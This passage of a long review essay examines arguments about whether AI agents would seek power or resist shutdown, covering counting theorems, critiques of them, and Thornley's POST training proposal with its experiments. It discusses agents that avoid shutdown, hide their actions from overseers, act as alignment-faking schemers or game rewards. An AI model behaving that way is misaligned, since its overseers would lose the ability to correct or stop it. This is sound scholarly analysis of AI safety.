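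Thorstad raises this separately as the problem of *designer neutrality*. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. In a 2026 paper on power-seeking, Thorstad asks how a claim about most shuffles of an agent's rewards applies to an actual agent. An agent that wants candy won't wait just because most shuffles of its rewards favour waiting. To apply to an actual agent, the claim has to be that the agent could easily have turned out differently, so that if we trained many such agents, many would have the shuffled rewards.

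Thorstad thinks this is often false. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value, but that doesn't mean he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. Similarly, a system with reasonably good training may be very unlikely to end up with murderous values, however many kinds of murder are available.

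This is closely related to the problem Thorstad calls *amorality*: the theorems leave open how an agent with some moral understanding and motivation would behave. Russell described a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its drug trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own, because an agent can understand a moral reason without being motivated by it.

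The comparison with people is also limited because we have observed enough people to know that few murder old ladies, but we have no such record for superintelligent agents. The example shows that we can't estimate the probability of a bad outcome by counting shuffles, not that the probability is low.

Thorstad makes the same complaint about an earlier theorem, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent moves resources between them to maximize the regions' total value. If the agent places no value on what happens in the region where people live, it will strip that region whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. Placing a little value on it isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent can lose at most 10 units of value from anything that happens in the human region, and resources from there would produce 15 units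 elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the human region. Thorstad replies that the designers decide how much weight each region gets. If they give the human region a large weight, the agent will move resources into it.

This reply relies on an idealization too. In the model, the agent has whatever weight its designers specify. Engineers can't set a trained network's values that way, so Thorstad would have to show that training reliably produces a large enough weight.

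### Counting sheep

Even if the theorems identify a danger, it may be easy to remove, a problem Thorstad calls *threat durability*. He suggests replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions.

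In the textbook grid from the early version of the 2021 paper, avoiding shutdown was optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. If we replace the "off" state with 90 new states and keep the other ten states where the agent can stay, the best destination is one of the new states for 90 per cent of reward functions.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues would face a problem whichever way they responded. If they accept the result, engineers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, and value them alike, then we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, which is how the theorem predicts that agents will avoid shutdown.

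Turner and colleagues might rescue part of their argument by counting *kinds* of outcome. A running machine can bring about many kinds of outcome, while being off is only one kind, however many states represent it. But sorting outcomes into kinds requires a substantive claim about which differences an AI system will care about, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

### A request in place of a button

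In his June 2026 paper on shutdown, Thorstad changes the problem before assessing the arguments about it. He replaces Thornley's button with a request, which people can make in any way they like. He considers only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because he wants to know whether the shutdown problem supports fears of one. Unlike Thornley, he allows the agent to encourage people to shut it down, since that would be welcome if the agent were about to cause a disaster. He then examines the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that obeys such requests and doesn't try to prevent them.

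Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's First Theorem uses his dog as an example. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, and it does. The dog's *unconditional* preference is to eat the thing, but its preference *conditional* on being told to drop it is not to eat it. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes an agent acting on its unconditional preferences, and that we have to add a request to the model to find out what the agent would do after receiving it.

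A request to shut down may change the agent's beliefs. In the earlier example, the agent expected a utility of 10 if it kept running and 4 if someone pressed the button, so it chose Prevent. Suppose the request convinces it that carrying on has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster with utility −100. Carrying on now has expected utility $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, which is less than 4, so the agent would rather shut down. Any chance of disaster above about 5.5 per cent would be enough. The agent still meets all the theorem's conditions, but its preference has reversed, so the theorem now implies that it will choose Cause. Thorstad's version of the problem allows this.

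The request also becomes part of the agent's history. If the agent blocks the button after someone has asked it to shut down, it has disobeyed. An agent that cares about people's wishes may mind this even if everything that happens afterwards is the same. If it does, it violates Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, and the theorem no longer applies.

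Both responses require the agent to have some concern for people. If it has none, the request serves only as a warning that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad says that defenders of the argument could assume an agent without this concern, but would have to state the assumption precisely and defend it. In his view the problem is unsupported rather than ill-posed. He asks for further premises and evidence, but he never says that it makes no sense to ask whether AI systems would resist shutdown, and his own version of the question has a true or false answer.

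### Amodei's complaint about hidden assumptions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar complaint in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses the argument that training on many different tasks will teach AI models to seek power, because power helps with all of them. He says people who conclude that disaster is inevitable have mistaken a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof." In his view, one of the most important hidden assumptions is that a model has a single narrow goal and chooses every action as a means to it. He says Anthropic's research shows that models are much more complicated. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, and later training can teach them how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve.

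A defender of the older argument could answer that power is useful because of how the world works, whatever current models are like. That may be true, but it doesn't establish that a model would seek power. A programming assistant might understand that taking over a data centre would help it finish its work and still have no inclination to do it.

Amodei criticises the informal argument, not the theorems, and offers a more modest alternative. He argues that AI models are unpredictable and develop many strange behaviours, of which some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. For example, a model trained on many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect itself to rebel. Amodei doesn't think we can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable, but he considers it a real risk. His argument doesn't involve optimal policies or utility functions, so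 it could be the kind of alternative support that Thorstad asks for. Thorstad would presumably ask why strange behaviour should become catastrophic.

### Replies to Thorstad

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to the 2024 paper. Tarsney, a philosopher, agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that agents tend to pursue power, and he tries to supply one. His agents maximize expected utility, and their utility functions can rank final outcomes in any way, without rewards that add up over time. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent achieve everything the other does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose the position with more power.

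Many positions can't be compared in this way. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent can either rule one out, leaving the other two equally likely, or favor one by giving it a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. If it values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, it gets 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and only 0.8 by favoring a good one. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it gets 0.5 by ruling out a bad outcome and 0.6 by favoring the good one. We can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

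The case is clearer for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that most expected-utility agents would be tempted by such power, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about a system with a real chance of such power than about one surrounded by strong rivals. This result is closer to the claim about catastrophe than the 2021 theorem is. It doesn't solve the problem of designer neutrality, because Tarsney still shuffles utilities and says he has given no reason to treat real systems' goals as random. He also says that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants proof before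 worrying, but his theorems don't show that the chance is anywhere near 50 per cent.

People can also reply that the informal arguments never rested on the theorems. Omohundro's argument about a chess robot came first, so it is no weaker if the theorems turn out to be irrelevant. In his 2026 paper on power-seeking, Thorstad addresses the informal case and accepts that training often goes somewhat wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. But a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and nobody needs to fear it. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad says no known example comes close, and many involve very simple systems. Small failures don't establish that large ones will happen,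 but the lack of catastrophic examples isn't very reassuring either, because we can't observe whether a system would disempower humanity if it isn't able to.

Thornley had argued that it would be hard to create *fully aligned* agents, which always do what we want. If he is right, people need a safeguard for when alignment fails. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants, but "he will not eat me." The disagreement is partly about whether failures occur together. If agents go wrong in many small, unrelated ways, few will also ignore an urgent request. But a flaw in training that gives an agent bad goals might also make it less willing to accept correction, and then the safeguard would fail in the cases it was meant for.

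Thorstad's version of the problem is also narrower than the original. Thornley's agent has to respect the button whether or not a catastrophe is coming, while Thorstad's has to obey only if its actions really would lead to one. Thorstad's requirements would therefore allow an agent to refuse to stop while emptying a company's bank account, or when its operators wrongly believed a catastrophe was coming. This restriction makes sense for an argument about existential risk, but engineers who want an off-switch for ordinary mistakes still have Thornley's problem.

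The dog example covers only part of the narrower problem. Thorstad requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, but in the example he has already given the order. A dog that obeys every order but still wants its disgusting snack has a reason to turn its back before its owner sees what it has found. Similarly, an agent that minds only disobedience has a reason to hide its actions so that nobody asks it to stop. An agent that treats requests as evidence of its own mistakes would want to hear them, as in the off-switch game, but only if it shares people's aims. Thorstad could answer that an agent that respects people's wishes would also mind hiding things from them. But that is another assumption about the agent's values, and he would have to defend it, just as he asks Thornley to defend his own.

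## The view that weaker assumptions give the same conclusion

In the candy example, the count worked because an optimal agent follows the highest reward wherever someone moves it. Many agents that are far from optimal do this too. In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli used this observation to drop the assumption of optimality and keep the conclusion. They presented the result as a step towards real systems, which can't observe everything around them and may not be even roughly optimal.

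### Moving the target

Their main illustration is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either an apple or a cherry. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore require him to stay alive.

A decision procedure takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function, and gives each outcome a probability. Let $A$ contain only the ghost and $B$ the two fruits, and let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the chance that the procedure picks something from $A$. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a shuffle $\phi$ of the parameter that always reverses a preference for the ghost:

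$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

The table shows the chance that each of four agents ends up with the ghost. The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility and the minimizer picks the lowest. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes picks a worse one. A *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, which here means a utility of at least 3.

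| Utility of ghost, apple, cherry | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 (swap ghost and apple) | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 (swap ghost and cherry) | 0 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 |

With the utilities in the top row, the maximizer chooses the ghost. After either swap, it chooses a fruit, so one goal that favours death corresponds to two that favour survival. (Starting from 10, 0, 5 gives the other three shuffles and the same chances.) In general, suppose $n$ shuffles each turn a preference for $A$ into a preference for $B$, and no two of them produce the same parameter. Then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour $B$ as favour $A$. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that an action leading to 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward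 functions, and the 2022 paper proves it.

An appendix by Turner and Tadepalli extends the result to an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, and to a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options. The result covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. It doesn't cover stubborn agents, which make the same choice whatever the parameter is, such as one that always takes the ghost or the robot that goes to candy out of habit.

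For some of these agents the result is rather weak. The satisficer is evenly split between death and survival in four of the six shuffles. The theorem counts only strict preferences, so it is satisfied because the satisficer favours fruit in the other two shuffles and never favours the ghost. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, because it never favours the ghost.

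Every column of the table adds up to 1 because an agent that responds only to the utilities of the outcomes, and not to which outcome is which, must choose each outcome equally often over all the shuffles. It therefore picks the ghost a third of the time on average, whether it chooses well, badly or at random. The two-thirds chance of survival comes from listing three outcomes, two of which need Pac-Man alive, and from giving every shuffle equal weight. The conclusion doesn't depend on optimality because it depends so heavily on how goals are counted.

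### Choosing outcomes and pressing buttons

The agents in the table choose among *outcomes*. An agent that pressed buttons at random would soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. The theorem still assumes a good deal of competence, because the agent must be able to reach whatever outcome it picks.

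The theorem's result also depends on whether the agent's goals are about its moves or about where it ends up. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If we assign utilities to the moves and shuffle those utilities, one of the other four moves is best under most shuffles, and the agent dies. If we instead assign utilities to the places where the agent could end up, climbing down the ladder is best under most shuffles.

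Turner and Tadepalli use this game to argue about learning algorithms. Here the thing to retarget is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a trained policy. Their model pays the agent at the end of each attempt, with a fixed amount for every key, sword, torch or amulet it holds. They then compare algorithms by how well they explore:

- DQN, a DeepMind algorithm, never learns to leave the first room. No change to the value of the items makes any difference, so nobody can retarget it to the other rooms.
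- A better algorithm might explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have fetched the sword. Swapping the two values makes it leave.
- Go-Explore, an algorithm that is much better at exploring, probably discovers most of the level, so it should be easier still to retarget.

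The middle case assumes that every kind of item has a different positive value, that training explores enough, and that the agent goes for the more valuable item once it knows how. The last assumption is already a large part of optimality. The example is also odd because an agent that leaves the room can get both items, which together are always worth more than the key alone. An optimal agent would therefore leave the room whatever the values were, and the swap matters only for an agent that has overlooked its best option.

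From such cases, Turner and Tadepalli predict that better training algorithms will be more retargetable. They think the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown only because such complicated sequences of actions were beyond what they could learn. Once agents can learn them, they expect most settings of the reward function to produce agents that seek power. This argument also assumes that different rewards would train different internal goals into the agent, which they present as speculation. A footnote in the paper cites Turner's earlier essay on why a reward function need not describe a trained system's goals. Turner later dismissed the paper as an irrelevant counting argument.

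This prediction is more useful than the theorem because engineers can check it. They can change what they reward and see whether the trained system's behavior changes. But a successful test would show only that the engineers can redirect the system. To predict what it will do, they would also need to know which rewards people are likely to use.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, weaken a different assumption. They allow that an agent may learn a goal other than the reward it was trained on, and ask which goals it could have learned. They call a goal *training-compatible* if everything the agent did in the situations it met during training was optimal for that goal.

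Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that nothing it could reach from there is a state it visited in training. The rewards of these new states can't have influenced its training, so if we shuffle them, a training-compatible goal stays training-compatible. The argument about shutdown goes as follows:

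1. Take any training-compatible goal for which shutting down is optimal.
2. Choose a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but collects the other reward on every visit. If shutting down is still better, the shutdown state must have the higher reward.
3. Swap the two rewards. The state with repeat visits now has the higher reward as well, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
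4. Do the same for each state of this kind. If there are $n$ of them, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding it.

The discount rate must be high enough for the repeat visits to count for more than one immediate visit.

Suppose there are ten possible end states. One is shutdown, and the agent could stay in any of the other nine forever. If exactly one of the ten states carries a reward, there are ten possible goals, and only one of them favours shutdown. If the ten goals are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 9/10.

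Other ways of drawing goals give very different numbers. Suppose each of the ten rewards is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Staying in a state forever is then worth 100 times as much as a single visit, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than 100 times as high as every other. The chance of that is about one in $10^{19}$. If being off gave its reward at every step, as in the 2021 model, the chance would be one in ten. The robot is the same in both calculations, which differ only in what the modeller decided being off is worth. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which rules out an agent that would rather be off than keep receiving negative rewards.

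They list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The agent in their proof still acts optimally, but for the goal it learned rather than for the training reward. The proof therefore avoids Turner's objection that reward and goal are different things, but this requires assuming that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random.

CoinRun supports only part of this. It shows that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, and that the agent may then competently pursue the wrong one. But the goal the agent learned, running to the end of the level, was simple and matched success throughout training. If the agent had learned a goal drawn at random from all those compatible with its training, its behaviour in the new levels would probably have looked nonsensical.

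### The same count predicts that networks can't add

The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raised a general objection to arguments of this kind, which *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes at length. They were responding to an argument, discussed by Carlsmith, about "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power. According to that argument, many different goals would give a system a reason to pretend, while a system that behaves well without pretending needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

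Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such pairs, and 19,999 possible answers for each. A network trained on a small set of these sums could give any answers to the rest and still fit its training data perfectly. If every way of filling in the remaining answers were equally likely, the network would get an unfamiliar sum right about once in 20,000 attempts, and the chance of it getting more than half of them right would be around one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet Caballero and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition in 2022, and it learned to solve problems it had never seen.

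The unfamiliar sums correspond to the unvisited states in Krakovna and Kramar's proof. Training doesn't directly fix the answers to these sums, so a uniform count allows any answer. Networks don't behave like this, which is strong evidence against using a uniform count to predict their behavior.

But the objection doesn't give us reason to expect a trained agent to accept shutdown. The new sums were of the same kind as the training sums, whereas Krakovna and Kramar asked about situations unlike anything in training. A network can also generalize from its training in an orderly way and still do the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent did. So the addition example removes the argument for the figure of 9/10 but doesn't give us another to replace it.

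Thorstad makes a similar objection using the example of an unattended albino snake. You have probably never had the chance to steal one, but you would walk away, because you have learned that stealing is wrong. It makes almost no difference that you could also kill the snake or use it to scare children. If an agent were equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, the chance that it would walk away would be at most one half, and would fall as we listed more things it could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems learn general features such as theft and danger, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

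In the same way, an agent that has seen shutdown requests in training may recognize a new one. Thorstad accepts that training may currently include too few of them, and that adding more could make systems safer. But the swap of rewards does not support this claim about what training contains.

One way to repair the counting argument is to count the settings of a network's adjustable numbers rather than the things a network could do. Different settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, exchanging two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. Some behaviours come from far more settings than others. A rule that gives correct sums may come from far more settings than all the random tables of answers that fit the same training data combined. To repair the shutdown argument, somebody would have to show that most settings that fit an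 agent's training also make it avoid shutdown.

Nobody knows how to do this. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* suggests that a theory able to answer such questions would probably be a fundamental contribution to explaining why networks generalize. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said that his arguments had always been about settings, or about a prior that favours short programs. Turner didn't believe such arguments were possible, since Hubinger also agreed that researchers don't understand the space of settings well enough. Even a correct count would be incomplete, because training starts from particular settings and changes them in small steps, rather than picking at random from those that fit.

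### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument and finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. Gallow's agent maximizes expected utility. How much it likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other, and before the draw there is no reason to expect it to like one world more than another.

If such an agent faces a single choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, and this includes "disable the off-switch" and "leave it alone" if we treat them as one-off acts. With three or more acts, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average, which tends to be middling, while an act whose outcome is certain can be as good or as bad as that outcome. Of three acts, the one that leaves less to chance is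 therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being the best.

This bias has no clear connection with survival. Gallow points out that if the agent is very disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its death. The bias is also limited when every act leads to different worlds, as Gallow thinks real acts do. With three acts to choose from, each then has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

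Choices that lead to further choices produce two more biases. Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes there are ten plans, and only one takes the first prize. An agent that can commit to a plan will therefore wait on the first day nine times out of ten, which is the same result as the one about candy and waiting.

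The remaining bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between two outcomes, and can first change its desires to guarantee that it chooses the second. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever outcome it likes better. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, it is comparing the better of two random values with a single one. When all three values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general principle behind this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument would not change the calculation, in which the agent judges every outcome by its current desires, but it does challenge the idea that any rational agent must judge this way.

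Gallow finds no bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement, and argues that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival or power, though the two may coincide in particular decisions. Shutdown looks like a case where they often would, because a robot that is off has no more choices to make. Gallow's results therefore weaken the worry about off-switches less than the worry about a machine that accumulates resources.

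Tarsney's 2025 paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from a similar random draw but is more favourable to instrumental convergence. It doesn't assume that the agent's utilities are independent, only that every shuffle of them is equally likely, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. According to the paper, a dead agent has one prospect left, and a living agent could presumably get the same prospect by doing nothing. Survival therefore offers everything that death does and usually more, so a random agent is more likely to choose it.

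This argument assumes that "dead" and "alive but idle" lead to the same outcomes. Gallow treats them as different worlds, and an agent might care about the difference. Turner and the critic who proposed adding a log of the agent's actions had much the same disagreement. The larger set of options can contain the smaller one when outcomes are described coarsely enough that several routes lead to each. If outcomes also record how they came about, no set contains another, and any bias has to come from something else, such as how much an act leaves to chance or how many choices follow it.

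Tarsney also tests a looser definition of power, under which one position has more power than another if its options include a copy of the other's with the outcomes relabelled. In one example, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down gives more power in this sense, since swapping the first two outcomes turns the only option for going up into one of the two for going down. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second always goes up, and one with the opposite preference always goes down. The two choices are therefore equally likely, since the additional option is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

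He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose, because of cases like the earlier choice between ruling out one outcome and favouring another. But when one position improves on another in every direction, almost every agent will choose the better one, and will accept some small risk to get it.

None of this shows that agents will take power from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without anyone having lost power. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the conditions for others to work out.

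An agent might also simply dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. This is reasonable until we know that the agent's trainers were trying to make it dislike seeking power. The prediction then depends on how well their training works.

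## The view that a false assumption points to a solution

Turner and Tadepalli weakened an assumption in the hope of keeping the conclusion. Thornley looks for an assumption whose failure would get rid of it. His theorems describe agents that often have a reason to manipulate the shutdown button and will act on it. To be sure that an agent leaves the button alone, we have to be sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions, so the list of conditions is also a list of things an engineer could try to change. (An agent that meets every condition might happen to be indifferent about the button whenever it matters, but nobody could count on that.)

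Thornley calls this kind of work *constructive decision theory*. Decision theorists usually ask how people choose, or how a rational agent would choose, but he asks how we would like artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. On this view, it can be welcome that an assumption is false of some agent, because that may be what makes the agent safe.

### Impossibility proofs in physics

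Physicists have long worked with *no-go theorems*, proofs that nothing can meet a set of requirements all at once. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no theory of "hidden variables" could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements. Hidden variables would be further facts about a particle that settle each result in advance.

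Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities always equals the sum of their averages. This is true of every quantum state. But if hidden variables determine every result, each average is just the result that the measurement would give, so the results themselves would have to add up, which is impossible. A particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions is +1 or −1 in suitable units, so the two results add up to −2, 0 or 2. A physicist measures the quantity that represents their sum along the diagonal, and always gets √2 or −√2.

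In a paper published in 1966, John Bell pointed out that there was no reason to expect the results of the three measurements to add up, because each needs a different setting of the apparatus and nobody can perform them together. David Bohm had already produced a working hidden-variable theory in 1952. In Bohm's theory distant particles influence each other instantly, which led Bell to ask whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature. In 1964 he proved, from assumptions of his own, that it must.

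The philosopher Radin Dardashti argues in *No-go theorems: What are they good for?* (2021) that physicists have often drawn the wrong lesson from such proofs, giving up the goal when they could have given up an assumption or changed the mathematical framework. Von Neumann's bad assumption showed where a successful theory would have to differ, and the question about hidden variables remained well-posed. Bohm's theory also had a drawback that somebody then had to work out.

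The comparison with shutdown is imperfect because a physicist has to find out which assumption about nature is false, while an engineer can try to make one false. But blocking the proof is not enough for the engineer, because an agent can violate a condition and still manipulate the button. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences violates Transitivity, but that is no reason to trust it with an off-switch.

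### Working down the list

Thornley therefore asks, for each condition, whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent under control.

Most conditions fail one test or the other. An agent that breaks Backward Induction doesn't think even one step ahead, so it is hard to see how it could be useful. Better Chances looks like a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. A useful agent might break Transitivity, but breaking it has no obvious connection with leaving buttons alone. Armstrong's utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence and has the defects that Soares and colleagues found in 2015.

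A more promising approach is to make the agent impatient by giving it less reward for later achievements, so that it would sacrifice little now to keep running later. But an impatient agent is also less useful, and the method works only if manipulating the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

On his first pass through the list, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes. He went on to pursue the Completeness condition.

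### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The proposal is called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still want more facts in a life of a given length, but it would have a preferential gap between every short life and every long one, even between a short life with no facts and a long life with five.

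The First Theorem then doesn't apply, because it predicts manipulation only from an agent that has a preference about the button. The theorem doesn't assume complete preferences, although *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) says that all the shutdown theorems do.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it holds a short life with five facts, and someone offers to swap it for a long life with three. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers a short life with four facts, and it may accept again, ending up with one fact fewer than it started with. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove flaws of this kind. But the agent can protect itself without completing its preferences by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

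A more immediate worry is that an agent with no preference about shutdown might disable its off-switch half the time. The worry arises because *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

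Their answer is that real choices are mostly between gambles, and that manipulation usually requires giving something up. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST, together with some other conditions, implies that an agent won't pay to shift probability between shorter and longer lives. The papers call this Neutrality, but they also use that name for a measure described below, so this report calls it the no-payment condition. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates it to a person who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then pays someone to bias the coin, when they could have just picked the option they wanted.

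In one of the team's test questions, a model has to draft a speech. There is a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case the draft scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, in which case it scores 9, so the expected score is 6. The model can spend time changing the chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but the time taken from the draft lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The expected score still rises to 6.5, so a model that maximizes it will interfere. An agent that meets the no-payment condition compares 3 with 4 and 8 with 9, and does not interfere because the score is lower in both cases.

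The protection depends on an assumption by Thornley and colleagues that whenever the agent could resist shutdown, it could also allow it in a way that is at least as good for every length of life and better for some. In the First Theorem's setting, manipulation doesn't leave the agent any worse off, so an agent with no preference may choose Prevent by chance. The assumption also applies only to options that leave the same lengths of life possible, so it doesn't directly cover an action that rules out early shutdown altogether, although few real actions are that certain to work.

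### A reward for not repeating oneself

To train this pattern, Thornley and colleagues have an agent play the same small game many times. It moves around a grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that postpones the end of the game. It can't remember earlier rounds or tell which round it is in. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns it

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of available game lengths, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this round's length, $m$ is the most it could collect in a game of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

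Dividing by $m$ makes perfect play earn the same at either length, so the longer game has no advantage. The other factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that has chosen the long game ten times in a row gets about 0.59 for a perfect eleventh long game and about 1.69 for a perfect short one. Alternating would earn the most, but an agent that can't tell the rounds apart can't alternate, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over two rounds, always choosing the long game earns 1.949, and tossing a fair coin earns 2.001 on average.

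Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this reward over more than one round scores as high as possible on two measures:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_{l}p_l\,\log_2 p_l$$

$$\text{Usefulness}=\sum_{l}p_l\,\frac{v_l}{m_l}$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability that the agent chooses a game of length $l$, $v_l$ is the average discounted value of the coins it collects in games of that length, and $m_l$ is the most it could collect in them. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths. With two lengths it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, about 0.47 if it splits them 90 to 10, and 1 if it splits them equally. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a game of the length it chose.

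The first experiment used a single grid and agents that store their behaviour in a table. After 131,072 rounds, agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin either way. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. The team's later web account, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds two language models, which answered multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo.

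| System | Neutrality, without and with the new reward | Usefulness, without and with the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table-based agent, one grid | 0.20 and 0.99 | 0.94 and 0.90 |
| Network trained with PPO, new grids | 0.00 and 0.75 | 0.67 and 0.74 |
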